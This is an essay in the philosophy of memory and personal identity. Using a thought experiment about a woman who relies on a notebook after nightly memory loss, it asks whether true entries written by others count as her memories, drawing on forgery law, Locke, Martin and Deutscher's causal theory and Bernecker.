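# Accurate forgeries: true memory entries written by someone other than the rememberer

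## Six ways a true memory entry can come to be written

An accurate forgery is a true entry about a person's past that someone else wrote but that passes as the person's own. The idea is relevant to philosophers of memory, who ask what makes a thought about the past a case of remembering, and to philosophers of personal identity, who ask what makes somebody today the same person as somebody who acted yesterday. Many people in both fields have held that the answer depends partly on where the thought came from, not just on whether it is correct. An accurate forgery is a good test of that claim because its content is right but its origin is wrong.

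Suppose Ines, who buys stock for a shop, loses all memory of each day overnight and starts again every morning from a notebook. One line in it reads "On Monday I agreed to take 40 crates". The line is true, and the handwriting is hers or so close to hers that nobody, including Ines, could tell the difference. When she wakes on Tuesday, nothing from Monday is left in her head, so she cannot check the line by thinking back.

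*Losing memories overnight* (Smith, Frascino and colleagues, 2010) describes a roughly similar real case. After a car accident in 2005, a patient called FL reported that her memory worked normally during the day but that she lost each day's memories during a night's sleep. According to The Psychologist, FL kept her memories after 36 hours without sleep and after an hour's nap. She could also sleep for four to six hours at a stretch without feeling that she had lost the day, and she began setting an alarm to wake her every three and a half hours. Ines has no such remedy. Her loss is also total by stipulation, while the account of FL's loss relies on her own reports.

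The line about the crates could have been written in six ways. In the simplest, Ines wrote it herself on Monday, soon after making the deal (the own entry). In the second, she wrote it, but water damaged the page, and an assistant copied the line word for word onto a clean one (the copy). In the third, Ines wrote nothing but told a colleague about the deal on Monday evening, and a few days later the colleague wrote the line in the notebook for her (the returned report).

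In the remaining three histories, the entry doesn't draw on anything Ines wrote or said. A colleague who was in the room when she made the deal wrote down what he saw (the witness's entry). An accountant who wasn't there found an invoice for 40 crates and worked out that Ines must have agreed on Monday to take them (the inference). A prankster who knew nothing of any deal made one up, with a day and a number, and happened to get everything right (the lucky invention).

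| Entry | Who wrote it | Where the information came from | Did it pass through Ines's own mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own entry | Ines | Her experience of making the deal | Yes |
| Copy | An assistant | Ines's own line on the damaged page | Yes, before she first wrote it down |
| Returned report | A colleague | What Ines told the colleague | Yes, before she told it |
| Witness's entry | A colleague who was in the room | What he saw | No |
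| Inference | An accountant | An invoice | No |
| Lucky invention | A prankster | Nowhere; he made it up | No |

The last column needs some care because Ines's mind did contribute to the witness's entry and the inferred one. Without her decision, there would have been no deal to see and no invoice to find. But her decision is what those entries are about, and neither writer drew on her experience of making it or her later memory of it. The prankster's entry lacks even that connection to the deal, since he would still have written 40 crates if she had agreed to 30 or to none.

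The word "I" ordinarily refers to whoever writes it. Read that way, the accountant's line is false, because the accountant agreed to nothing. The line counts as true in all six histories because anyone who finds it in Ines's notebook, in what looks like her handwriting, will take "I" to mean Ines, and the line is true of her.

Every entry except Ines's own is a third-party entry, meaning that it was written by someone other than the person it is about. Third-party entries need not be forgeries. If the witness had written "On Monday Ines agreed to take 40 crates" and signed his name, his entry would not have been one. His line is an accurate forgery because he wrote it as "I" and matched Ines's handwriting. The same is true of the copy, the returned report, the inference and the lucky invention.

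### False about its origin

A true sentence can be a forgery, because a forgery misrepresents where something came from. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, finds that all artistic forgeries involve deliberately misrepresenting the origin of the work. Irvin adopts a definition by the philosopher Michael Wreen. Roughly, a forged Vermeer is not a genuine Vermeer, but somebody presents it as one in order to deceive. The definition fits the prankster's line well enough if we replace Vermeer with Ines and paintings with notebook entries. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about counterfeits, which Prospect takes up. A counterfeit may be an exact copy of the real thing, and then its only flaw is "how it was made".

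Wreen's definition fits the copy less well, because the assistant may have wanted only to rescue a spoiled page. Medievalists use the word more loosely. *Rethinking Medieval Forgeries* describes it as a technical term for a text or object that is not what it purports to be, and says it can cover later additions made for any reason. This looser usage suits Ines's case better. When she opens the notebook in the morning, she is in the same position whether the person who wrote the line was kind, careless or malicious, so the definition of an accurate forgery does not depend on motive.

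English law also separates what a document states from how it was made. Section 9 of the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, in *Part I Forgery and Kindred Offences*, lists the ways in which a document can be false. For instance, it may purport to come from a person who did not make it, to have the authority of someone who never gave it, or to have been made at a different time or place. Nothing in the list depends on whether the contents are true. Making a false document is a crime only if the maker also intends somebody to accept it as genuine and, because of that, to act in a way that harms themselves or someone else. The Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Forgery and Counterfeiting*, adds that a lie in a document does not necessarily make the document a forgery.

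The separation is not complete. The same guide describes how the Court of Appeal once treated a valuation certificate as a false instrument because the jewellery it valued did not exist. The court later upheld that decision but limited it to documents that people can properly make only in certain circumstances. A diary entry may be a little like this. Someone who reads "On Monday I agreed" will assume that the writer knew about the deal from taking part in it. The witness's line is wrong about who wrote it and about the writer's part in the deal, though the writer was present. The accountant's line also gives a false impression of how the writer knew about the deal, and the prankster's line falsely implies that the writer knew about it at all.

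Archives contain accurate forgeries. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, an introduction to the study of how documents come into being and what makes them genuine, describes medieval charters that were forged to replace lost ones. Fire or war often destroyed charters, and people then treated the rights in them as non-existent unless there was other proof, so the owners drew up new charters containing the same information. Duranti considers these replacements legally false because the seal and signature are counterfeit, and diplomatically false because their form does not quite match the practice of the time and place they claim, but historically genuine because the information in them is true. A modern birth certificate with the wrong date on it by accident is the opposite case, since it is legally and diplomatically genuine but historically false.

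It is unclear how many medieval forgers were restoring the truth. The historian Michael Clanchy argued that much of the forging in old English monasteries after the Norman Conquest put long-standing claims into the written form that new rulers and courts demanded. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* accepts this for ancient houses such as St Albans and Glastonbury, but finds many forgeries that do not fit this explanation. Breamore, a small Hampshire priory dating only from the 1130s, produced a charter in the name of King Henry I, and nearly all the properties it listed were in dispute. The charter credited the priory with a church and land at Whitsbury that their owner had given to Reading Abbey. Breamore then used it to obtain a genuine confirmation from Henry II. Mason (1988), in *Post-conquest forgeries of charters*, lists early Westminster Abbey charters that range from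 likely copies of real grants to outright inventions, and notes that scholars often disagree about their authenticity. A reader of real records has to establish truth and authorship separately, whereas in Ines's case the truth of the line is given.

### Truth, remembering and being the same person

Whether the line is true, whether Ines remembers the deal when she reads it, and whether the line helps make her the person who made the deal are separate questions, though a yes to one is easily mistaken for a yes to the next. In all six histories the line is true and has the same wording and handwriting. Because Ines cannot tell the histories apart, reading the line is also the same experience for her in each. So if she remembers the deal in only some of them, or if the line ties her to Monday's buyer in only some, the difference has to come from how the line got there.

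To ask whether Ines remembers, we need to distinguish two kinds of memory. Episodic memory is the recollection of a particular event in one's past, such as giving a talk in Budapest. Factual memory, which psychologists call semantic memory, is remembering that something is so, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. People also have factual memories about their own lives, so subject matter alone does not separate the two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who visited the CN Tower as a child and knows it only because their parents later told them about it. The entry classes this person's memory that the visit took place as semantic.

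What distinguishes episodic memory is disputed. The psychologist Endel Tulving at first defined it by the information it holds about what happened, where and when. But a factual memory can hold the same information, and the line in the notebook already records what happened and when. Other accounts distinguish episodic memory by the person's grasp of how the present memory relates to the past event, or by what recollecting feels like. Some philosophers think only episodic memory should be called memory. Ines might remember *that* she agreed to take the crates without remembering agreeing, so a claim that she "remembers the deal" could mean either.

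A memory trace is a lasting state, produced by an experience, that later helps to produce the recollection of it. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, note that this idea is old. Plato compared memory to impressions in a wax tablet, and the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher compared it to the grooves of a record. In 1966 Martin and Deutscher set out the causal theory of memory, the view that remembering an event requires a causal link of the right kind to one's past experience of it. On their account, the trace carries the influence of the experience forward until the recollection occurs, and the rememberer does not look at it. Ines does look at her notebook. By stipulation she has no trace of Monday in her head, so if anything serves as a trace in her case, it must be on paper.

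The question about being the same person is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual rather than exactly alike. The damaged page and a perfect copy of it would match in every word and still be two pages. Ines on Tuesday has lost a day's memories and so differs a good deal from Ines on Monday, yet she may be the same person. The question is also about what makes her the same person, and not only about what would be evidence of it. A signed contract in a drawer would be good evidence that Ines made the deal, but nobody would think it was part of what made her the one who did. *Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman, 2024) draws the contrast in general terms: perhaps memories make people who they are, or perhaps experiences do that and memories only provide self-knowledge.

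### Locke's proposal

The idea that a mental link of this kind could constitute identity goes back to John Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he added a chapter on the subject to the second edition of *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694, after William Molyneux encouraged him to write it. Locke distinguishes being the same man, meaning the same living human animal, from being the same person. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places, and its identity reaches as far back as its consciousness of past actions and thoughts. If the soul of a prince, with all the prince's consciousness of his past life, entered the body of a cobbler, the cobbler would then be the same person as the prince, though everyone else would take him for the same man as before.

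Locke's formula is sameness of consciousness and does not include the word "memory". Schechtman points out that Thomas Reid, an early critic, suggested that being conscious now of a past experience could only mean remembering it. Most later readers have followed Reid, and twentieth-century philosophers rebuilt the proposal around quasi-memory, a state like memory in content and causal origin that leaves open whether the rememberer had the experience.

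Several of Locke's examples resemble Ines's case. In one, someone has irretrievably forgotten part of his life, and Locke replies that he is the same man who did the forgotten things but need not be the same person. In another, memory and forgetfulness alternate by day and night, and Locke counts two persons. Ines's case is harsher in that her memory of Monday never returns. Locke was concerned with responsibility. He calls "person" a forensic term, one that assigns actions and their merit to whoever did them, and the supplier who is owed for 40 crates also has an interest in that assignment. His formula doesn't settle whether a sentence in a notebook could extend Ines's consciousness back to Monday, or whether it would matter who wrote it.

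Locke saw that consciousness of a past act could be mistaken. Because it is a present representation of the act and not the act itself, he could find nothing in the nature of things to stop a mind from being presented, "as done by itself", with something that another agent had done. Having no better answer, he trusted that God in his goodness would not let one being suffer for another's deeds in this way. Locke's example attributes a deed to someone who didn't do it, whereas an accurate forgery attributes to Ines a deed she did do, by a route that may have had nothing to do with her ever having been conscious of it.

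## Why a matching account of the past is not yet a memory

When Ines reads that she agreed on Monday to take 40 crates, she then has a correct account of something she did. Martin and Deutscher argued in "Remembering", their 1966 paper on the causal theory, that a person can have such an account and still not remember. They worked mostly by cases. When a set of conditions seemed sufficient for remembering, they looked for someone who met them but did not seem to remember, and then added a condition to supply what that person lacked.

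Martin and Deutscher were reacting in part to a view of memory associated with David Hume, on which a person remembers by inspecting something present in the mind, such as an image, and then inferring from it what happened in the past. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, explain that some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle mocked this view, and that Martin and Deutscher thought philosophers had then moved too far from it. If memory is just retained knowledge, for example, it is hard to say how remembering an event differs from remembering what one has heard about it. What Ines does each morning fits Hume's view almost exactly, except that she inspects a page instead of an image.

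Martin and Deutscher proposed three criteria for remembering, which they considered each necessary and together sufficient. The accuracy criterion is that the person now represents the past thing within certain limits of accuracy. The observation criterion is that the person observed the thing, if it was public, like a car accident, or had it, if it was private, like an itch. The causal criterion is that the person's experience of the thing was "operative" in producing a state or series of states in them that in turn helped to produce the present representation.

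A person can represent the past without a mental image, by saying something or even by painting. Martin and Deutscher imagined a painter who paints, in detail, a scene he saw as a child, and they held that he is remembering it even though he thinks he is inventing it. According to Michaelian and Robins, the philosopher Dorothea Debus argues instead that a genuine memory must also be something the person is disposed to take into account when judging what happened, and the painter has no such disposition. He has kept something from his past without knowing that it is his, whereas Ines knows that the deal was hers but has kept nothing of it.

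A simple example supports the observation criterion. Langland-Hassan points out in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that he cannot remember the Battle of Waterloo because he was not there. He adds that being there would not have been enough, since a patient who accurately pictures their own heart surgery based only on the surgeon's description does not remember it. The observation criterion already excludes this case, because the anaesthetised patient observed nothing. To show that remembering requires more than accuracy and observation, we need a case of someone who observed an event and then retained nothing of it.

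### An account that matches by coincidence

*Remembering and relearning*, by Álvarez, retells a case from Martin and Deutscher in which someone sees a car accident and later forgets it completely. A second person, who knows nothing of the accident, suggests to the witness that they saw one at a certain place and time. The witness accepts the suggestion, describes an accident they claim to remember, and by coincidence gets every detail right. Even so, it seems wrong to say that they remember the accident they saw. According to Martin and Deutscher, this is because the witness's experience did nothing to produce the description. If the accident had involved a bus, the witness would still have described a car.

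An accurate account of the past can fail to be a memory even when nobody else supplied it. Michaelian and Robins imagine Roger, who goes to a magic show and later has an accident that wipes out his memory of his past and leaves him prone to making up stories about it. One of his stories happens to match the show perfectly. He still isn't remembering the show, even though nobody planted the story. The same is true of the lucky invention in Ines's notebook. Suppose Ines herself, rather than a prankster, had written the line on Sunday to try out a new pen, forgotten about it, and then happened to make exactly that deal on Monday. The line would be true and in her own hand, but it would give her no more of a memory than the prankster's line does.

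The causal criterion excludes these coincidences, but "operative" needs explaining. An experience can cause a memory even if the person would have ended up with an accurate account without it. *Causation in memory* (Andonovski 2021) describes two partners who see the same event. One of them later recalls it unaided, but if that recollection had failed, the other would have told the story, and the first would have ended up with an accurate account anyway. The first partner still remembers, because the backup was not used. Martin and Deutscher therefore defined an operative condition as a cause that may be necessary or sufficient for its result but need not be either. It must actually have helped produce the result, even if something else would otherwise have done so.

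### Kent and Gray

A causal link to the experience is still not enough to make an account a memory, as Martin and Deutscher's best-known case shows. Kent is in an accident and tells his friend Gray what he saw. In a second accident, a blow to the head destroys Kent's memory of a whole period, including the first accident. Gray discovers this and repeats to Kent the details Kent had given him. After a while Kent forgets that anyone told him about the accident, but he keeps the information. He can now describe the first accident accurately, and he may believe he remembers it.

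Kent's account is accurate because of what he experienced, whereas the witness in the suggestion case was right by coincidence. If the accident had gone differently, Kent would have told Gray something different, and Gray would have told him something different back. Kent's experience helped produce what he told Gray, and through Gray it helped produce the state in Kent from which he now speaks. Langland-Hassan accepts that Kent meets the original causal criterion. Martin and Deutscher nonetheless thought it clear that Kent does not remember the accident, though he does remember what Gray told him.

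Martin and Deutscher added a clause about prompting to exclude Kent. It requires the past experience to be operative in producing the state that finally produces the representation "in the circumstances in which he is prompted". Langland-Hassan reads this as requiring the immediate cause of the representation to be a state that arose when the person observed the event. Kent has no such state, because the second accident destroyed whatever the first had left in him. But Martin and Deutscher also allowed a succession of states, which could run from Kent's brain to Gray's and back again through conversation. Langland-Hassan suggests ruling this out by requiring all the states to be of the same kind.

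The verdict on Kent seems obvious, and Langland-Hassan offers a comparison to support it. Kent has learned about the accident in much the way anyone could have, by listening to Gray. A stranger at the same table would learn the same details by the same process, and the stranger would not be remembering the accident. Unlike the stranger, Kent was in the accident, but nothing it left in him contributes to what he says. Gray's details did come from Kent in the first place, which explains why Gray is right, but Kent still got them back in the same way the stranger got them.

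The causation in Kent's case is not itself defective. *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory* (Robins, 2016) argues that such a chain is wayward only when we are asking what remembering requires. On this view, settling Kent's case requires a fuller account of remembering, not a better theory of causes.

Kent's case is an example of relearning, in which a person completely forgets an event and then gets the information back from an outside source. Álvarez notes that philosophers of memory usually add two more steps, in which the person forgets having got the information back and then seems to remember the event. Ines has taken neither step when she puts the notebook down, because she knows she has just read about the deal.

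The outside source may instead be someone describing their own experience of the event. In a case that Álvarez adapts from Robins, Pete rides a rollercoaster with his friend Peggy, loses the memory in an accident some months later, and then hears all about the ride from Peggy's point of view. Like Kent, he forgets that he was told and claims to remember. Excluding Kent takes the prompting clause, because his own experience started the chain that led back to him. Martin and Deutscher's causal criterion already excludes Pete, since it requires the experience to be his own and Peggy's account comes from hers.

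### When outside help revives a memory

People who get help from others often do remember. Sutton and Windhorst quote a conversation from a study of older couples, in which two partners try to recall the shows they saw on their honeymoon some 50 years before. One says the singer John Hanson was in one of them. The other then recalls the title, *Desert Song*, which the first had been unable to find alone but recognises at once. In prompting like this, outside help combines with a surviving trace to produce a recollection.

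As Michaelian and Robins read them, Martin and Deutscher thought that a person can remember with a great deal of outside information, provided that a state left by the original experience is also active. The amount of help therefore does not separate prompting from relearning. A single word may bring back a whole evening, or a friend may have to supply most of the story before the person remembers any of it. At the extreme, a person can repeat only what the prompt supplied, like the student in another of Martin and Deutscher's examples who reads chemical formulae off marks on his palm.

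Deutscher later returned to Kent and varied the story. Now the accident begins to come back to Kent as Gray talks, and he feels that much more than Gray has told him is about to come back too. Deutscher thought that this Kent is remembering. Something similar could happen to Ines if her overnight memory loss were less than total. She might read the line about the crates and find herself thinking of the seller's green coat and of how he first asked her to take 60. The notebook mentions neither detail, so if they were correct, they would be good evidence that some of her memory of Monday had survived.

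Extra details are only evidence of remembering, though, and sometimes poor evidence. Sutton and Windhorst suggest that the original Kent, with no trace of the accident left, might come to believe Gray so firmly that the belief brings up images and feelings from elsewhere in his mind. Further plausible details would then seem to return to him, and some might even be true. Martin and Deutscher thought that the more unusual an accurate detail is, the more likely it is to come from the experience. Correctly reporting that a seller had a coat would be very weak evidence, while correctly reporting his opening demand for 60 crates would be stronger, unless sellers always open at 60.

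### What the surviving state must be like

An experience can also leave behind a state that is active at the moment of prompting and yet is not a memory. Michaelian and Robins describe a case in which Roger is hypnotised while watching a magic show, and from then on can enter a highly suggestible state. His friend Lane later tells him about the show while he is in that state, and he accepts what Lane says. Without the suggestibility he acquired at the show, Roger might not have accepted the story, so the experience is operative through a state in him when Lane prompts him. But he isn't remembering the show, because the suggestibility has nothing in particular to do with conjuring and would have led him to accept a story about a circus just as readily.

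Martin and Deutscher concluded that the state must carry something of what the person experienced. They wrote that it must be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, to the extent that the person can accurately represent that thing. They thought this clause completed the analysis. On their account, a memory trace is a state of this kind.

The structural analogue is the most criticized part of the analysis. Sven Bernecker, whose causal theory builds closely on Martin and Deutscher's, calls it "wholly implausible". He thinks it commits them to the view that the mind and the world each divide naturally into elements in only one way, so that the elements of one could line up with those of the other. Sutton and Windhorst reply that Martin and Deutscher required only that the trace have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Martin and Deutscher also denied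 that a perfect analogue makes sense, and doubted whether it means anything to speak of *all* the features of a thing. In his entry on memory in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deutscher likewise presents the idea as not involving perfect harmony between an event and a recollection of it.

The reply answers Bernecker's objection, but the weaker claim then looks too weak. Roger's suggestibility is presumably a complicated brain state with many more features than the number of details he could list about the show, so counting features will not exclude it. Sutton and Windhorst also say that there must be a trace of every detail a person can recall. This version excludes the suggestibility, because no part of that state is a trace of the show, but it no longer depends on structural similarity. Michaelian and Robins recommend dropping structural analogy from the theory and keeping the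 requirement that the trace represent the past experience. They regard structural analogy as a disputed account of how mental representation works in general, which a theory of memory can do without.

Even the reduced requirement worried some critics. Eddy Zemach complained that it allowed philosophers to "dictate to science what to discover in the human brain". Norman Malcolm had the opposite worry, that Martin and Deutscher were bringing a scientific notion into the everyday concept of memory. Michaelian and Robins describe the theory as an empirical bet that traces exist, whatever they are physically made of. If traces don't exist, either people remember much less than they think or the theory is wrong.

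### The six entries

In all six histories, Ines meets the accuracy criterion, because she has read the line and can represent the deal correctly, and the observation criterion, because she was there when the deal happened. The histories first differ on the causal criterion. Her experience of making the deal is a cause of her own line, the copy and the returned report, but not of the lucky invention.

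The witness's entry and the accountant's inference are less clear cases. Neither writer drew on Ines's experience of the bargaining, but that experience presumably led her to say yes, so in a very loose sense it helped to produce both lines.

However we settle that, every entry fails the prompting clause. Ines retains nothing from Monday, so when she reads an entry on Tuesday, no state that arose from making the deal can affect what she thinks.

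| Entry | Did Ines's experience of the deal help to produce the line? | Does she remember the deal, if nothing of Monday survived the night? | Would she remember it, if a trace had survived and the line revived it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own entry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returned report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Witness's entry | At most by leading her to agree | No | Yes |
| Inference | At most by leading her to agree | No | Yes |
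| Lucky invention | No | No | Yes |

On Martin and Deutscher's analysis, Ines is in Kent's position, with a page in place of Gray, so she is no better off reading her own entry than reading a colleague's. This is probably the most surprising row, because a diary seems to preserve its writer's memories. Andonovski gives writing down one's experiences, forgetting them and reading about them years later as a classic example of the wrong sort of causal chain. Robins, as Álvarez quotes her, compares remembering to passing an exam by studying, and relearning to passing it with a notecard up the sleeve. The comparison holds whether the student wrote the card or bought it.

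The last column supports the same point with the opposite case. If a trace of Monday had survived, the prankster's line could have revived it just as well as Ines's own line, and she would then have remembered the deal because of a sentence somebody made up. Who wrote the line may matter a great deal for other questions, such as whether she should trust it. But on this test she remembers only if a state left by the experience is at work, which depends on what happened in Ines and not on who wrote the line. Martin and Deutscher did not insist that such a state must be inside the body, but they did not count looking something up as remembering it.

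A true entry could also combine with a partly mistaken trace, which makes it harder to say whether the result is a memory. Sutton and Windhorst describe a person who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue, but later remembers it as green after someone they trust says it was. The earlier recollection had the better causal history but was less accurate. Sutton and Windhorst think that, to accommodate such cases, Martin and Deutscher might have to give up requiring either accuracy or an unbroken causal chain.

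Martin and Deutscher could reply that they required an analogue only to the extent that the person can represent the thing accurately, which suggests judging a recollection detail by detail. If Ines had kept a hazy memory of agreeing to 30 crates and reading the notebook changed the number to 40, she would remember agreeing to take some crates but would have learned the number from the page. This works as long as the remembered details can be separated from the learned ones. Sutton and Windhorst doubt that they usually can, because they think people ordinarily assemble a recollection from several sources.

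### Whether every memory needs a causal link

Someone might reject the whole procedure and say that a true account of an event one lived through is a memory, wherever it came from. This objection has some merit. If the supplier asked Ines on Tuesday whether she remembered how many crates she had agreed to take, she could glance at the notebook and say "Yes, 40", and he would probably be satisfied. The arguments against the objection are not conclusive. Álvarez observes that the case for separating remembering from relearning has rested mainly on intuition. Martin and Deutscher call it "clear" that Kent does not remember, and later writers call this judgment intuitive or eminently plausible.

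A problem with the proposal is that, if truth and past experience are sufficient, the lucky invention gives Ines a memory. Remembering an event ordinarily helps explain why people are right about it, but in the prankster's case nothing explains why the account is right. Bernecker defends the causal theory on these grounds, arguing that without a causal process, nothing would account for the remarkable correlation between what people seem to remember and what happened. Andonovski compares this to someone who keeps winning the lottery. After enough wins, we would conclude that something connects the guesses to the draw.

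Andonovski accepts that this is a good reason to think that memory in general depends on causal links to the past, but argues that it does not follow that each memory has one. In a model with invented numbers, a person seems to remember a certain kind of event on 29 of 100 occasions. The event really happened on 25 of those 29, so the apparent memories are right about 86 percent of the time. On 22 of the 25 accurate occasions, the event led to the apparent memory through some intermediate state, such as a trace, but on the other three it did not. The memory system is reliable because of the causal link, yet 12 percent of its accurate results came about without that link.

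Andonovski claims only that reliability cannot rule out such memories, not that the model proves they exist. The case for their existence has to rest on more realistic examples. Suppose you go to the same coffee shop every day for a year, and on one visit you are too preoccupied with work to take much in. Later you think back to that visit and correctly picture the barista, the counter and what you ordered, all from general knowledge. General knowledge can be surprisingly accurate. In an experiment by Mark Steyvers and Pernille Hemmer, people named objects they would expect in a type of scene, such as an office, without seeing the particular scene. Their first guesses were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people who had looked at the scene for ten seconds. In another of Andonovski's examples, a person has lost all trace of an event, but friends have described it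 so often that the person now seems to recall it.

A follower of Martin and Deutscher can accept all of this and still say that the coffee drinker made a good guess about that morning, and that the three accurate results without a link in the model were not memories. The experiment shows how accurate people can be about scenes they haven't seen, but nobody would say that its subjects remembered those scenes. The examples help Andonovski only if we already accept that an accurate product of a normally working memory system is a memory. Simulation theorists do accept this, for reasons of their own.

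The appeal to explanation counts against the lucky invention but not against the witness's entry, because the fact that a colleague watched the deal and wrote down what he saw explains why Ines is right about it. Andonovski points out that a causal chain of the wrong sort can explain accuracy as well as one of the right sort. So the best argument for requiring some causal link gives no reason to require a trace in Ines, and Martin and Deutscher have to rely on the verdict about Kent to exclude the witness's entry.

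Andonovski's argument concerns people who seem to remember, so it hardly applies to Ines at breakfast. She has read a sentence and believed it, but she does not yet seem to remember anything. If by the afternoon she has forgotten the notebook and pictures herself shaking hands over 40 crates, the two sides will disagree about her too.

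## What Bernecker's theory says about copied, transplanted and manufactured memories

Martin and Deutscher did not insist that a memory trace must stay inside the body of the person who remembers. Sven Bernecker, who rebuilt their theory in books published in 2008 and 2010, goes further. Suppose surgeons took the trace of Monday's deal out of Ines's brain and put it back the next morning. On Bernecker's view, she would remember the deal whether they put back the original trace or an exact replica. She would not remember it if they built a trace of the deal from scratch, even if everything in the trace were true.

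A built trace that happens to be true is the closest thing in Bernecker's theory to an accurate forgery. His position requires a real difference between copying a trace and building one, and it is not obvious that his conditions establish one.

### Bernecker's conditions

*Précis of memory* (Bernecker, 2010) summarises Bernecker's book *Memory: A Philosophical Study*. The book is mainly about memory for facts, which he calls propositional memory. In his view, it may or may not come with mental images. If Ines remembered that she agreed to take 40 crates, this would be propositional memory whether or not she could picture the handshake.

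Let t1 be the time of the original experience and t2 the time of remembering. Let p\* be what the person S thought or perceived at t1, and p what S has in mind at t2. Trakas (2010), in *A critique of the causal theory of memory*, sets out the 2008 version of the theory in this notation. With the details that Bernecker gives in later work, S remembers that p only if:

1. S represented at t1 that p\*.
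2. S represents at t2 that p, and p is true.
3. p is identical with p\*, or sufficiently similar to it.
4. S's representing p\* at t1 is a cause of S's representing p at t2, by way of a memory trace that persists between the two or an unbroken series of traces.
5. The trace is at least an INUS condition of S's representing p at t2.
6. If S had not represented p\* at t1, S would not represent p at t2.

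Condition 3 allows memories to lose detail but not to gain it. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects the idea that memory works like a photocopier. Someone who saw a blue jay in a mulberry tree can later remember that there was a bird in the tree, because the original thought entails the remembered one. Someone who noticed only a bird cannot remember that it was a blue jay, even if it was one. People may also change tenses and words like "today" to keep the same thought as time passes, so "I am agreeing" can become "I agreed on Monday".

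Condition 4 is the trace condition. Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, defends it against Bertrand Russell, who suggested that a past experience might produce a recollection with nothing in between. Bernecker asks where the information is in the meantime, rather than objecting that such action across time is impossible. Russell could say that the person keeps a disposition to recall the event, but then something has to explain how the disposition lasts, and Bernecker thinks that any explanation will bring back something like a trace. He accepts that the evidence for traces was not conclusive and treats them as theoretical constructs needed to make sense of memory. Bernecker (2025) looks back at his work in *Remembering Memory* and repeats that there is no memory without at least minimal traces.

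The term "INUS condition" in condition 5 comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. It means an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. Suppose a short circuit sets fire to a house. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, because the fire also needed dry wood nearby and nobody at home to put it out. It was non-redundant, because the wood and the empty house would not have started a fire without it. The three together were sufficient, but they were unnecessary, because an arsonist could have burned the house down instead. In remembering, the trace corresponds to the short circuit and a reminder corresponds to the dry wood.

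Bernecker uses this condition to distinguish remembering something when prompted from merely repeating the prompt. It is hard to apply when the prompt contains everything, as Ines's notebook does by giving the day, the deal and the number. Even if she had kept a trace of Monday, the line alone would have been enough to make her think that she agreed to take 40 crates, so the trace seems redundant. Robins objects that Bernecker's account is too strong to allow prompting, and the objection seems strongest when the prompt is complete. Bernecker could answer that a surviving trace would also give Ines details such as the colour of the seller's coat, and that the line is not sufficient for this fuller recollection. This answer helps with people who recall more than they have just read, but not with someone whose trace holds only what is on the page.

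### Matching the past by luck

Condition 6 excludes cases in which an experience causes an impression of the past that is true only by luck. Bernecker (2017) describes Jane, who is severely depressed and convinced that nobody likes her. When somebody is friendly to her, she later misremembers the encounter as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later seems to remember that Jennifer disliked her. Her impression is true, and the meeting helped to cause it. But she would have had the same impression if Jennifer had been charming, so Bernecker concludes that she does not remember. He holds that in genuine remembering, a different experience would have led to a correspondingly different recollection.

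The condition also rules out freak causes. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* retells a case about perception in which Smith is awake during brain surgery and has only the visual impressions that the surgeon's activities produce. A crow flies across the operating theatre and startles the surgeon, who knocks an electrode, which by chance gives Smith an impression of a crow flying across the theatre. The impression is accurate and the crow caused it, but Smith isn't seeing the crow, because he would presumably have had the same impression if a pigeon had startled the surgeon. A knocked electrode could also give a patient a true impression of something they once experienced, but they would not be remembering it, even if that experience had somehow led to the knock.

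Taken literally, condition 6 excludes too much. In Andonovski's example, two partners see the same event. One recalls it unaided, but the other would have told the story if he had been unable to. If the first partner had been looking the other way during the event, he would still have ended up with an accurate account, because his partner would have supplied it. He therefore fails condition 6, although he seems clearly to remember the event.

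The 2001 paper contains a way around this problem, because Bernecker there applies the counterfactual test to encoding (the step from the experience to the trace) and not to retrieval (the step from the trace to the recollection). He imagines Bert, who has taken a drug that makes him accept any credible suggestion about his past. If prompted, Bert would have repeated the story even without a trace of the event, but nobody prompts him and he recalls the event by himself. Bernecker counts this as remembering because what matters at retrieval is what actually produced the recollection, not what would have produced it otherwise. The partner who recalls the event unaided also passes this version of the test, since he would not have had his trace of the event if he had been looking the other way.

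### Moving and copying a trace

None of the six conditions specifies where the trace has to be. On Bernecker's account, a trace carries information from the experience to the recollection and helps to produce the recollection. If a trace did both after a night outside the brain, or if a replica took over its content and did both instead, the chain from experience to recollection would still be unbroken. Bernecker therefore treats the chain's location as inessential and accepts a series of traces as readily as a single lasting one. Even ordinary brains don't keep memories in a fixed form. Bernecker (2017) cites evidence that a molecular process has to run constantly to maintain long-term memories, and that blocking it can erase them.

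Bernecker has changed his mind about whether a trace moved from one person to another can give rise to memory. In 2001 he held that it could not, because the trace had to derive from an experience of the person who carries it. By 2010 he allowed it as long as the content of the memory does not refer to the rememberer. In *Further thoughts on memory* (2011), he explains that this condition follows from the requirement that memories be true. A memory that *I* did something is true only if I am the one who did it, whereas a memory that Ines did something is true if she did it, no matter who has the memory.

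Suppose surgeons moved the witness's trace of the deal into Ines. The trace would represent that Ines agreed to take 40 crates, and on the later view she could use it to remember that Ines agreed, but not that she herself agreed. Condition 3 lets a memory contain only what follows from the original thought without extra premises, and to get from "Ines agreed" to "I agreed" she would need the premise that she is Ines. If the surgeons edited the trace to represent the deal in the first person, as the witness did when he wrote "I" in the notebook, the result would be true of Ines but still not a memory.

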